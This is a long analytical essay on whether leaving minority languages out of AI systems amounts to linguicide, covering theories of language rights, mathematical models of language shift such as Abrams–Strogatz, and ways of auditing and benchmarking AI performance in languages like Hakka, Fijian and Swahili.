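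Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar hold that when parents accept schooling that will cause their children to lose a language, their acceptance reflects the power of the state, which need not use force if it can persuade people. Those in charge praise the dominant language as modern, belittle the other as backward, and present the schooling as help. Parents who have heard this all their lives may sincerely want their children to switch.

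Salikoko Mufwene, a linguist at the University of Chicago, distrusts this way of talking. In *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, Mufwene (2016) treats languages as tools that people adapt or replace as their circumstances change. He rejects the idea of language rights separate from human rights, and doubts that saving a language always serves the people associated with it. Powerful groups do not always impose their languages. The Franks adopted Latin after conquering Gaul, and the Normans adopted English after conquering England. In much of Africa, the European language remains confined to a small elite, who need local languages to get a fair price at the market. He thinks that whether people keep a language depends mostly on whom they have to work and live with.

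Mufwene writes that most speakers intend to be bilingual, not to abandon their language, and notice the loss only in hindsight, once they have too few occasions left to speak it. He comes closest to his opponents on this point. In his account, Native Americans moved to English because it let them compete in the new economy, but they did so after losing their land and finding that they could not live off barren reservations. Mufwene calls that adaptation, while Skutnabb-Kangas would point to the soldiers and settlers who took away the alternative. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains why a mother spoke English to her child and the other identifies who put her in that position.

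The underlying disagreement between Skutnabb-Kangas and Mufwene is whether parents had to choose between languages at all. Skutnabb-Kangas thinks the choice is false, because well-run schools can teach children both. Catalonia partly supports her, since native Catalan speakers there learned Spanish and still passed on Catalan, though they had the support of a regional government. Mufwene would reply that a school cannot keep a language alive if its pupils then have nowhere to use it. A fair test of whether parents chose freely is whether they would have kept both languages if both had been equally useful. Many Hakka parents might say yes, which would make their choice constrained, but not the result of a plan to destroy Hakka.

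Later regret is a weaker guide than Dorian's argument suggests. Some studies link language loss among Indigenous young people in North America to joining gangs, which the researchers explain as a search for a lost identity. Zwisler notes that these studies tend to ignore other disadvantages that could lead them to join gangs.

### Manegacha

Refusing a language resources falls between banning it and leaving its speakers a free choice. Gerald Roche, a political scientist at La Trobe University, lived and worked on the northeast Tibetan Plateau for eight years and then studied four villages there, where about 8,000 Tibetans speak a language called Manegacha. China has about 300 languages and spends mostly on Mandarin. In *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI*, Roche reports that Manegacha gets nothing from the state: no schools, books, mass media, street signs, medical translation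 or emergency services.

Money is only one of the pressures on Manegacha speakers. Many Han Chinese regard Tibetans as backward and possibly seditious, and other Tibetans discriminate against Manegacha speakers for not speaking Tibetan as their own language. The villagers cannot campaign for better treatment because China tightly restricts civil society. Roche believes these conditions drive people towards dominant languages, and he sees them in some form wherever languages are endangered.

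Whether this is linguicide depends on the definition. Roche mentions no law against speaking Manegacha at home, so under Cobarrubias's distinction this looks more like letting a language die than killing it. But Roche calls the lack of funding wilful, and the same state funds Mandarin generously in the same region. Under Zwisler's definition, the answer depends on whether officials meant to reduce the use of Manegacha or merely did not care about it. Roche's short essay cannot settle that, but a state that controls the schools, the media and the right to protest bears much more responsibility for the loss than a bystander would.

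Roche argues that a state that has refused to pay for a street sign will not pay to develop AI, and that AI would do nothing about the discrimination or the lack of political rights. He grants that companies are expanding their coverage, as when Google announced 110 new languages for Google Translate in 2024, including Tibetan. But Tibetan is another dominant language for Manegacha speakers, so its addition, the nearest thing to support they have received, could increase the pressure on them. His argument is strong against the hope that AI will rescue languages like Manegacha, but it is less informative about languages whose speakers have schools, some money and a responsive government.

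### Does leaving a language out of AI count?

Suppose a large company sells an assistant that works well in Mandarin and badly or not at all in Hakka. The company has not banned any language, and its neglect looks most like letting a language die. A charge of linguicide would have to rest on intent, coercion, foreseeability, duty and power to act.

Intent is the hardest to show. The 1948 draft required intent to destroy the language, and Skutnabb-Kangas and McCarty's definition requires deliberate elimination. A company that leaves out Hakka because it has little data and expects few customers does not intend to eliminate the language, and would probably welcome the extra users. The best argument for finding intent in such cases is that people intend what they knowingly bring about. In English murder cases, a jury may find intent if the defendant knew that death was virtually certain to result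 from his actions, even if he did not want it. A company that kept neglecting a language, knowing that the language would die out as a result, would be in a similar position. But no company knows this about any language, because nobody has yet shown that missing AI support changes what parents speak to their children.

Coercion is hard to establish, because nobody arrests a Hakka speaker for typing in Hakka, and she can close the chatbot and speak Hakka with her sister. However, Hassanpour distinguishes killing by the state from killing by the market, and identifies the market as the main killer of small languages in North America and Australia. No government there would stop a First Nation from publishing a daily newspaper in its language, but the cost prevents it just as effectively. A speaker may likewise have no real alternative if she can only book a doctor or claim a pension through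 an assistant that does not understand her. But the health service or pensions office that closed its counter has then done more to force her than the company that supplied the software. Market pressure is real, but calling it coercion stretches the word so far that it would cover every unprofitable newspaper.

The case against companies is strongest on foreseeability. They know, or could easily find out, which languages their systems handle badly, and warnings about the consequences for small languages are now common. They can foresee that some people will get worse service or none, but they cannot foresee language death with any confidence, because it depends on several further, uncertain steps. Governments that ran subtractive schools had decades of research available to them, and companies have nothing comparable yet. If good studies do find that poor coverage changes how families speak,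 companies will no longer be able to plead ignorance, as Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar say states no longer can.

Human rights law puts the duty to protect language rights on states. Skutnabb-Kangas and Phillipson, in *A Human Rights Perspective on Language Ecology*, distinguish negative rights, which protect people from discrimination, from positive rights, which oblige a state to create the conditions in which people can exercise their rights. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to deny minorities the use of their own language, and the UN's Human Rights Committee reads it as also requiring states to take action. Companies are not parties to the Covenant, so a private firm that chooses not to offer Hakka is in much the same legal position as a publisher that publishes no Hakka novels.

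A company can still take on a duty. If it contracts to run a public service for a region where people are entitled to use Hakka, it owes them service in Hakka. It arguably also owes something to a community whose recordings it used to train a commercial product. But a duty to serve people does not include serving them against their will. Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, treats the suppression of a language by force as the clearest case for outside support, and otherwise gives great weight to what the community feels. Some communities may not want a company to have their language at all, and it would then be right to leave it out.

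How much a company can do for a language varies greatly. A company that can add 110 languages in one announcement can hardly claim to be helpless, and for a language like Kurdish, with tens of millions of speakers, the main obstacle is the company's priorities. Manegacha, by contrast, has no books or broadcasts to train on. A company would have to record villagers in a place where the authorities might not allow it, and even a perfect Manegacha assistant would not give the villagers schools in their own language or a political voice. It is unfair to blame a company for failing to save a language it had no means of saving.

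An ordinary omission does not aim to reduce or destroy a language, so it is not linguicide under definitions that require such an aim. "Neglect" is an accurate and damning enough word for a company that could cheaply support a language, knows that its speakers are asking for it, and does nothing. People shut out of a health service should not have to prove such an aim to have their complaint heard.

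A company that does not aim to destroy a language can still take part in linguicide if it knowingly acts on behalf of someone who does. Suppose a government that is suppressing Kurdish orders a company to remove the language from its assistant, and the company complies to keep its licence. Its engineers may bear Kurdish no ill will, but they would be helping to enforce a ban whose purpose they understood, and so would be taking part in linguicide.

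## How a small loss of usefulness can tip a bilingual community

A company that leaves Hakka out of its assistant may harm the language without meaning to. The harm seems small compared with the effects of schools and jobs, but it could matter a great deal if a language is close to the point where losing speakers makes it lose still more. Physicists, mathematicians and economists have modelled when languages reach that point. None of their models includes AI, so they help explain how AI might affect a language, but not how large the effect would be.

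### The Abrams–Strogatz model

Most later work builds on the model in Abrams and Strogatz's *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (*Nature*, 2003). The model assumes a population with two languages in which everyone speaks exactly one and anyone can meet anyone else. Let x be the share of people who speak the minority language, so that 1 − x speak the dominant one. Let s, between 0 and 1, be the minority language's status, meaning the social and economic opportunities it gives its speakers relative to the other language. The dominant language's status is 1 − s, so the two languages offer the same opportunities when s is 0.5.

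People can change language in either direction. In a given year, a speaker of the dominant language takes up the minority language with probability

c · s · xᵃ

and a speaker of the minority language goes the other way with probability

c · (1 − s) · (1 − x)ᵃ

A language therefore attracts more people the more speakers and status it has. The constant c sets the overall speed at which people switch languages, and the exponent a sets how strongly the attraction depends on the number of speakers. A language with twice as many speakers attracts people twice as strongly if a is 1, and about two and a half times as strongly if a is 1.31.

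To find how the minority share changes, multiply each probability by the share of people it applies to, and subtract the losses from the gains:

change in x = (1 − x) · c · s · xᵃ − x · c · (1 − s) · (1 − x)ᵃ

Suppose 60% of a town speaks Hakka, Hakka's status is 0.45 and a is 1.31. Hakka then gains speakers at a rate of 0.092c and loses them at a rate of 0.099c, so it shrinks even though most people in the town speak it.

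The share stands still when gains equal losses. Dividing both by c · x · (1 − x) leaves s · xᵃ⁻¹ = (1 − s) · (1 − x)ᵃ⁻¹, and rearranging gives the tipping share:

x / (1 − x) = ((1 − s) / s)^(1/(a − 1))

When a is greater than 1, this balance is unstable, so the two languages cannot coexist permanently. If the minority language's share of speakers rises slightly above the tipping share, the language becomes more attractive and keeps growing until everyone speaks it, while a share slightly below the tipping point shrinks until nobody does.

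Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to the decline of minority languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. To their surprise, the value of a was roughly the same across cultures, averaging 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table gives the tipping share for that average and for one standard deviation above and below it.

| Status of the minority language (s) | Tipping share if a = 1.31 | If a = 1.56 | If a = 1.06 |
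|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.48 | 56% | 54% | 79% |
| 0.45 | 66% | 59% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 79% | 67% | over 99% |
| 0.35 | 88% | 75% | over 99% |

When *a* is 1.31, each 0.01 of status lost near the top of the table raises the tipping share by about three percentage points. The exact figures are very uncertain, though. In the other columns, the tipping share for a language with a status of 0.45 ranges from 59% to 97%, depending on *a*, which varied this much between regions.

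### What it would mean for AI to lower a language's status

Chang points out that a minority language can become less useful relative to the dominant one even while its speakers value it as much as before. In the model, this is a fall in s, the minority language's relative status. An assistant that helps people in Mandarin therefore lowers the status of Hakka, even if Hakka itself remains as useful as it was.

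In a hypothetical town, 70% of people speak Hakka and its status is 0.45. The tipping share, below which Hakka declines, is 66%, so Hakka is safe. If good AI assistants in Mandarin lower its status to 0.43, the tipping share rises to 71% and Hakka starts to decline. Nobody has measured whether AI lowers any language's status, or by how much.

The decline would also be very slow. *Language extinction and linguistic fronts* (Isern and Fort, 2014) gives c as about 0.145 a year for both Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, and Welsh in Wales. At that rate, the town would take more than 80 years to go from 70% Hakka speakers to 65%, because gains and losses almost cancel out near the tipping share. In that time, a new factory or a change in the schools could easily reverse or hide the trend.

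A larger loss of status would show sooner. If Hakka's status fell to 0.35, its share in the town would fall to 65% in about ten years and 55% in about twenty-five. After roughly nine years the share would drop below 66%, and restoring Hakka's status to 0.45 would no longer be enough to save the language. If the model is right, a large loss of status that lasts a decade is a reason to worry, while a small one is unlikely to show up in any survey.

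Governments can also raise a language's status. Abrams and Strogatz cite Quebec, where laws, education and advertising slowed the decline of French. When the researchers added a policy that adjusts status in response to a language's decline, their model settled into a stable mixture of both languages. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes another remedy, weakening the pressure to conform. In the model, this means lowering *a*, and both languages survive if *a* falls below 1.

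### What is wrong with the model

In *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling language competition*, Zhang and Gong (2013) object that status has no concrete social meaning and that researchers can obtain it only by fitting the curve to a decline that has already happened. A planner therefore cannot look up the status of Hakka and lower it to account for AI. Zhang and Gong replaced status with quantities they could calculate from censuses and maps, such as the size of each population and its distance from the region. Starting from Wales in 1901, when 15% of people spoke only Welsh and 35% spoke both Welsh and English, their model tracked the next hundred years with an error of about 3%.

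The tipping point is also doubtful. It exists only because the model lets speakers of the dominant language take up the minority one in large numbers, which Isern and Fort say almost never happens. They show that under the best fit for Quechua in Huánuco, Spanish speakers would start switching to Quechua wherever more than 75% of people spoke it. The best fit for Wales, with a = 0.92, implies that Welsh would stop declining at about 3% of the population.

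In Isern and Fort's own model, people shift only towards the dominant language, so there is no tipping share. The minority language always dies out unless something outside the model intervenes, and greater pressure only speeds this up. They fitted the model successfully to the same declines in Scotland, Peru and Wales, so records of declining languages cannot show whether a tipping point exists. To find out, researchers would need to study languages that recovered.

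The model's most serious fault, when used to judge AI's effect on language loss, is that it has no bilinguals. In the model, a Welsh speaker who takes up English loses Welsh at once, and the data counted people who spoke both languages as Welsh speakers. Abrams and Strogatz knew that bilingual societies exist, but thought that most had been separate monolingual communities that had only recently begun to mix. The people who might switch to Mandarin to use a chatbot are all bilingual, so the model leaves out the people whom the claim about AI concerns.

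### Adding bilinguals

*Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2005) adds a bilingual group to the original model, along with a number, k, for the similarity of the two languages. When people take up a new language, a fraction k of them keep the old one too. Mira and Paredes fitted this model to Galician and Spanish, which are so close that speakers of one can partly follow the other. They found a k of 0.80 and a status for Galician of only 0.26. With that status and their fitted a of 1.50, Galician would survive in the original model only if 89% of the population spoke it. With bilinguals included, it can survive indefinitely alongside Spanish if k is high enough.

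Other models with bilinguals give the opposite result, according to the review *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017). In a model by James Minett and William Wang, one language always dies, and when researchers ran the model on a network where everyone is closely connected, bilinguals sped up the extinction. Mira and Paredes assume that bilinguals attract learners to a language as strongly as monolinguals do, whereas Minett and Wang assume that only monolinguals attract learners, so in their model a Galician speaker who also knows Spanish gives nobody a reason to learn Galician. Later work found that both languages can survive if people see bilinguals strongly enough as speakers of the other language and if few people stop being bilingual.

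Which language bilinguals choose to speak is therefore crucial. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco, 2021) models this preference separately from a language's status and number of speakers. In the model, adults can learn a second language but never forget one. Loss happens between generations, when a bilingual dies and is replaced by a child who speaks only one language. The child is more likely to speak only the dominant language if it has higher status, if more people speak it, and if bilinguals prefer to use it. In one example, a language with a status of 0.43 has no monolingual speakers left but survives in a small bilingual community because bilinguals prefer it 55 to 45.

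According to the model's equations, that community would die out if its language's status fell from 0.43 to 0.42, or if its bilinguals came to use both languages equally. Louf and colleagues chose these values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real community, but the example shows that a small loss can tip a bilingual population too. AI could affect either quantity, by making the dominant language more useful or by leading bilinguals to use it more.

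Louf and colleagues also simulated Belgium, gradually making the other language easier to learn and then returning the ease of learning to its original level. The French–Dutch boundary re-formed in a different place. Undoing a change does not necessarily undo its effects, which is a reason not to count on fixing poor AI support later.

Domains can also protect a language. *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (Ammosov, Efendiev and Grenoble, 2025) describes an earlier model by Anne Kandler and colleagues in which social pressure turns a steady share of monolinguals into bilinguals, whatever the size of each group. This lets bilinguals survive alongside monolinguals. The earlier model would apply to a town that uses Hakka in the temple and Mandarin in the office. Ammosov and colleagues add ethnic identity and find that the numbers of monolinguals and bilinguals can rise and fall in cycles,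 though they have not fitted their model to a real community.

In the most recent test against data, *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without bilinguals in six places. In five of them, including Wales and Scotland, the estimated direct shift from the minority language to the majority one was slower in the model with bilinguals. Part of this difference is probably arithmetic, because a model without bilinguals must treat every change as direct.

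Status is central to these models, but Yang and colleagues' evidence for its role is fairly weak. The data favoured unequal status over equal status by a factor of less than three for both Welsh and Gaelic, two of the languages Abrams and Strogatz used to make their case. For the United States, Yang and colleagues estimated that people moved from English to Spanish faster than from Spanish to English. They suggest that policies encouraged people to learn Spanish, but their model leaves out immigration, so it may have counted Spanish-speaking immigrants as people who had switched from English.

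*A systematic and interdisciplinary review of mathematical models of language competition* (Boissonneault and Vogt, 2021) found that these models had mostly used little data and few of the factors that sociolinguists study, though recent models used more of both.

### Choosing a language in each conversation

Schools in the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales keep producing bilinguals, and the law supports the minority languages, yet many bilinguals rarely use them. In *A behavioural model of minority language shift*, Uriarte and Sperlich (2021) explain this with a game in which bilinguals choose a language for each conversation.

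Two strangers meet in Bilbao, where everyone speaks Spanish and some people also speak Basque. Neither can tell by looking whether the other speaks Basque. A bilingual can use a strategy called Reveal, which is to open in Basque and switch to Spanish if the other person does not understand, or one called Hide, which is to open in Spanish and use Basque only if the other person does so first. Bilinguals prefer Basque, but switching to Spanish is awkward, and some think it rude to address a stranger in a language the stranger may not know.

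Opening in Basque makes a difference only when the other person is a bilingual who is hiding. Someone who was going to open in Basque would have done so anyway. Let α be the share of people who are bilingual, p the share of bilinguals who reveal, g the extra pleasure of speaking Basque, and f the frustration of having to switch. Revealing is worth α(1 − p)g and costs (1 − α)f. People copy whichever strategy works better until the two are equal, which happens when

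p = 1 − (1 − α)f / (αg)

Suppose 30% of people are bilingual and the pleasure is four times the frustration. Then 42% of bilinguals open in Basque, and when two bilinguals meet, they speak Spanish about a third of the time, although both would rather speak Basque. A bilingual would do better to stay with Spanish if all the others opened in Basque, and to open in Basque if none did. At this ratio, nobody would open in Basque if bilinguals made up less than 20% of the population, a case that Uriarte and Sperlich's assumptions exclude.

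This explains why the use of Basque lags behind knowledge of it, but not why use falls. If the pleasure and frustration stayed fixed, people would speak more Basque as the number of bilinguals grew. Uriarte and Sperlich add that as bilinguals become more common, they think their language is safe and care less about using it, so both the pleasure and the frustration shrink. Bilinguals may then drift into Spanish or mix the two languages. Schools can therefore produce more Basque speakers while each one makes less effort to use the language.

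The share of bilinguals in the Basque Country rose from 22.3% in 1993 to 28.4% in 2016. Over the same period, street use of Basque, which surveyors measure by listening to conversations in public places, rose from 11.8% to 13.7% in 2006 and then fell to 12.6%. In Bilbao the share of bilinguals grew from 9.6% in 1997 to 24.3% in 2011, while street use fell from 4.5% in 1997 to 2.5% in 2016. If people in Bilbao met at random and bilinguals always spoke Basque to one another, about 6% of conversations would be in Basque. In Bermeo, a coastal town where most people are bilingual, street use fell from 60% to 34% between 2006 and 2016.

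The evidence of falling use is weaker for Ireland and Wales. Daily use of Irish dropped from 9% in 2002 to 2% in 2006, but from 2006 the census counted only use outside education. Daily use of Welsh was 13% in two surveys about a decade apart.

Uriarte and Sperlich fitted a curve for each language and survey year to predict local use from the local share of bilinguals. The curves mostly agreed with ones drawn without any theory, but each had three adjustable numbers, and Uriarte and Sperlich accept that other theories could fit as well. Because they refitted the curve for every survey, the model describes the Basque decline after the event and does not forecast it. The Basque surveyors left out conversations that mixed languages, so some of the decline could be a move to mixing.

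Uriarte and Sperlich call status "meaningless" in these societies because both languages are official and bilinguals value them equally. But one language can still be less useful in practice, and AI could widen that difference without any change in the law.

In their game, an assistant that understands only Spanish would also count as one more monolingual. If a fifth of a bilingual's conversations were with such assistants, the chance of being understood in Basque would fall from 30% to 24%, and the share of bilinguals who reveal that they speak it would fall from 42% to 21%. This holds only if people follow the same habit with assistants as with strangers. They may well not, since they know in advance which languages an assistant understands.

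### Is it efficient for everyone to speak one language?

Some economists would not regard tipping as a loss. *Your Language or Mine?* (Caminal and Di Paolo, 2017) summarises their argument, which treats languages like technical standards. A person who learns a widely spoken language also benefits everyone who can now talk to her, but she ignores that benefit when deciding whether to learn it, so too few people do. Jeffrey Church and Ian King concluded in 1993 that governments should subsidise learning the majority language and leave minority languages to their own communities. In 2000 Eric Jones argued for convergence on a single world language. On this view, policies that protect small languages serve narrow interests and leave everyone else worse off.

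The argument is a good one for everybody sharing a language, but a much weaker one for giving up another, because bilinguals can already talk to everyone.

Caminal and Di Paolo reply that people also care which language they speak, and that this affects whom they marry or do business with. Suppose Ana, a Spanish speaker, and Bernat, a Catalan speaker, are ideal partners, and the match is worth 10 to each. Bernat would lose 12 by living in Spanish. Ana would lose 14 by living in Catalan, 8 because she prefers Spanish and 6 from the strain of speaking Catalan badly. Each would lose more than 10 by giving way, so they part, although together they would gain 20 and lose only 12 if they lived in Spanish. If Ana had learned good Catalan at school, her loss would fall to 8 and they would stay together. Teaching her a language she did not need for communication would have made both better off, provided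 that the lessons cost less than the gain.

Practically everyone in Catalonia speaks Spanish, so speaking better Catalan does not help people there understand one another. Even so, Caminal and Di Paolo found that the 1983 school reform made native Spanish speakers more likely to have a Catalan-speaking partner and to speak Catalan with that partner.

This supports teaching a minority language to its neighbours as well as its own children, but only where the two groups often meet and lessons are affordable. The result could differ for a language with a few hundred speakers. The efficiency argument also leaves out the harm caused by language shift itself. Abrams and Strogatz mention that the shift to Spanish in Huánuco has been so fast that a child cannot talk to his or her grandparents.

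## How to measure what AI can do in a language

To estimate how far AI lowers the status of Hakka, we first need to know how much worse it works in Hakka than in Mandarin. The lists of supported languages that companies publish with their products are the easiest evidence to find but among the least useful, because they rarely show which tasks each product can do in each language. An app that translates written Hakka may not recognize spoken Hakka, and a speech system trained on recordings of newsreaders may fail to recognize a farmer's speech.

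A language can also be listed as supported but missing in practice. *Left Behind* (2026), a study of 2,000 chatbot responses, found that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower when prompted in Kazakh or Mongolian than in English. The worst performer, the only model designed to cover many languages, replied in a related but wrong language. Someone who reads neither language could have concluded from those replies that the prompt's language was supported.

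### Auditing one language

A small test with local speakers is more informative than any list of supported languages. For example, a town council in Taiwan that wanted to know whether an assistant works as well in Hakka as in Mandarin would need two or three people who speak both languages well, and a few weeks.

1. List what speakers need. Ask people of different ages what they would use an assistant for, and write down whole tasks, such as dictating a message to a cousin or asking whether two medicines are safe together. The list should cover speech, writing, search, translation and advice, and forty tasks are enough for a first audit. If people mostly speak the language and seldom write it, many of the tasks should be spoken ones.
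2. Put every task into both languages. Write half of them in Hakka first and half in Mandarin first, then have a bilingual translate each into the other. If they all start in Mandarin, the Hakka versions will sound like translations and may ask about things that nobody discusses in Hakka. Keep the instructions in the language being tested as well.
3. Run each task three times in each language, in a new conversation each time, and record every attempt. Suppose a chatbot gets a Hakka request right seven times in ten. At least one of three attempts will succeed 97% of the time, but all three will succeed only 34% of the time. A sales demonstration can show the best attempt, while a patient has to live with all of them.
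4. Have two native speakers grade the answers separately, without knowing which product wrote them. They should decide whether the person could finish the task, whether the content was right, and whether anyone in the town would put it that way. They should also note how many extra messages or corrections it took, because functional parity means equal effort as well as an equal result.
5. Check dialects, spelling and slips. Repeat the spoken tasks with speakers of Sixian and Hailu, the two main Hakka dialects in Taiwan, and with old and young voices. Accept any spelling that the community uses, but mark down an answer that mixes several. Count every reply that drifts into Mandarin. Written Hakka and Mandarin share most of their characters, so only a Hakka reader will reliably notice.
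6. Compare the languages task by task. Count the tasks that worked in one language and failed in the other, and ignore those that worked or failed in both.

The results might look like this, counting a task as finished if at least two of the three attempts succeeded.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Finished in Mandarin | Finished in Hakka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Writing | 8 | 8 | 5 |
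| Search | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Translation | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Advice | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 36 | 24 |

Suppose thirteen tasks worked only in Mandarin and one worked only in Hakka. If the assistant were equally good in both, each of those fourteen tasks would be as likely to favour one language as the other, and a split at least that lopsided would come up about once in 550 audits, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The one-task gap in translation, however, could easily be luck. The overall score of 24 out of 40 also hides the most important result, that the assistant mostly fails at speech, which a family would need to talk to it at home.

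Steps 3 and 4 take the most work, but recent research shows why an auditor should not skip them. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked AI models the same grammar questions three times. Within a language, a model's best and worst runs typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy, about twice what chance would produce. Three professional linguists per language also wrote test sentences and checked one another's, removing about one sentence in six. AI graders would save time, but they are least consistent in low-resource languages, where the audit is most needed. Forty tasks in two languages, with three attempts at each, produce 240 answers. At three minutes per answer, each grader needs about twelve hours.

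### Classes and counts

A planner considering hundreds of languages cannot audit them all and has to start from published measures. The best known are the six resource classes that Pratik Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020, which sort languages by how much text, both plain and labelled by people, was available to train AI. Class 0 languages have almost none, and class 5 languages, such as English and Mandarin, have plenty. Researchers still use the classes to choose which languages to test, but they describe the training text available in 2020, not what a product can do now. They also omit some languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) drew its test languages from classes 0 to 4 and found no class for Ayacucho Quechua.

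In 2013, the linguist András Kornai asked which of 8,426 languages people would go on to use online. He estimated that no more than about 5%, or roughly 420 languages, would become digitally alive, as Khanna and Li (2025) recount in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*. Kornai also found that a language documented online but no longer used in daily life has very little chance of coming into wider use online, however much more documentation people add. He made his estimate nearly a decade before chatbots reached the public, so it doesn't account for software that writes in a language whose speakers seldom write it.

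In 2022 Gary Simons, one of the two linguists who devised EGIDS, and his colleagues checked which languages 143 platforms and tools support. They used seven categories, from having any content in a language to having a speech assistant for it. Only 33 languages, or 0.4%, had full support. This survey is a better guide than a company's own list because it covers many companies and separates kinds of tool, but it records only whether a feature exists, not how well it works. Burkert and colleagues list the survey's support level for each of their thirty languages. Czech, Maltese and Fijian are all rated "Vital", the level below full support, but in the translation test Maltese scored 0.74 out of 1 and Fijian 0.29.

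Khanna and Li compare a language's offline strength, measured by its number of speakers and its EGIDS level, with how much online content it has. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and very little digital content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal. They classify 27% of the world's languages, around 2,000, as "Invisible Giants", which are strong offline and almost absent online. The name fits Javanese better than most of the others, because the cutoff for offline strength is the median, and the median language is small.

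None of these counts includes how speakers use the tools. *Digital resources and language use* (Drude, Ingason and colleagues, 2017) studied Iceland, Norway and the Faroe Islands and proposed that any assessment of a language's digital health should record use as well as availability. A spellchecker that nobody uses adds to a count of tools but does not help the language. Figures on use also need careful interpretation. People use AI less where low-resource languages prevail, but a low figure does not show whether poor quality is the reason.

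### Scores from 2026

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer to measuring quality, but many that companies quote for languages other than English do not measure language ability. Developers often translate a mathematics contest into several languages or set a general-knowledge quiz in each. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared six versions of openly available models. Their ranking on a translated mathematics contest almost exactly matched their ranking on an English one (correlation 0.94) but was unrelated to how highly users rated them (−0.09). Most errors were failures of reasoning, and the models did nearly all their reasoning in English whatever the language of the question. A company can therefore report a higher multilingual score because its model has become better at mathematics.

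Skorobogat and colleagues suggest testing models with round-trip translation. A model translates a passage from English into another language and then, without seeing the original, back into English. A judge compares the two English texts, so testing a language like Fijian doesn't require a grader fluent in it. Scores on this test correlated with users' ratings (0.94), but that check covered only seven major languages, including Chinese, French and Spanish. The openly available models scored below 50 out of 100 in the low-resource languages and above 88 in the high-resource ones. The usual threshold for a usable translation is 80.

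The broadest results for 2026 models come from Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS. They had 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, translate the same English sentences into 29 languages. Three AI judges rated how much of the meaning each translation kept on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The judges' average rating agreed well with that of three professional linguists (a correlation of 0.78), and the agreement was no worse for low-resource languages. The table gives the average score of all models on the fifty hardest sentences.

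| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web pages | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 310 | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua (Cusco) | under 1 | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Translation quality closely followed a language's share of web pages, and Maltese was the main exception. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to Maltese being an official language of the European Union, which has produced many careful translations. A small language can evidently do well if an institution keeps paying people to write in it.

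Round-trip translation can overstate how well a model writes an endangered language, because the same model translates in both directions. It may write clumsy Fijian, understand its own clumsiness and still produce good English. To test grammar directly, the researchers gave models sentences that linguists had written to trick them. One Fijian sentence about eating fish used *kana*, "to eat", where the grammar requires *kania*, "to eat something", and three of five models accepted it. On the whole set, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 68% of sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Models did far better on ordinary errors. The scores cannot be used to rank languages, because each language had its own sentences, but a teacher should not rely on a chatbot to catch a pupil's subtler mistakes in Fijian.

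The translation table has no score for English because every sentence is translated from English. *AfrIFact* (2026) allows a direct comparison by testing how well models check factual claims when given the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 98 to 99 out of 100 in English and averaged 82 to 83 across ten African languages, with a low of 71 to 73 in Swahili and a high of about 90 in Amharic. *AfriNORM* (2026) asked about Yoruba social norms, and GPT-5 got 98% right when prompted in English and 89% in Yoruba. These percentages are consistent with a set of 65 questions. If that is the number, the gap is six questions, and its size could easily change with a larger set.

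Swahili shows how much a language's score depends on the task. It came last in *AfrIFact*, yet the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that an older model, Gemini 2.0, sorted Swahili texts by topic about as well as English ones. A planner who saw only one of these results would misjudge what AI can do in Swahili.

Models seem to read low-resource languages much better than they write them. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* gave five models the same questions about articles in 18 languages. The average loss in the lower-resource languages was only 0.016 greater than the loss in Portuguese. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* found that translating into African languages was notably harder than its other tasks. A Yoruba speaker may therefore find that an assistant understands her question in Yoruba but gives its best answer in English, which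 an audit that tested only comprehension would not detect.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages is narrowing, at least in translation. Between the earliest and latest models that Burkert and colleagues tested, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the ten low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in the nine high-resource ones, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34 in about two years. On the judges' original scale, the low-resource average rose from 2.3, where a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong, to 3.0, where the translation keeps the core meaning but loses something important. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in these languages, or 4.0 on the judges' scale, which means a minor loss of detail. Part of the narrowing happened because the high-resource languages had little room left to improve, but the low-resource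 gains are still large. An audit from 2024 is already out of date, and the Hakka council should repeat its own whenever the assistant changes substantially.

The claim about AI mostly concerns languages outside this comparison. All thirty languages compared are at EGIDS levels 0 to 2, meaning that a country or region uses them officially. Fijian and Guarani count as low-resource, but they are national languages. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled written standard and an authority behind it, because otherwise nobody could say which sentences were wrong. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two alphabets. A language at level 6b, where some parents have stopped passing it on, will often lack an agreed standard and have less text online than Fijian. Nobody has shown that the gap is narrowing for such languages.

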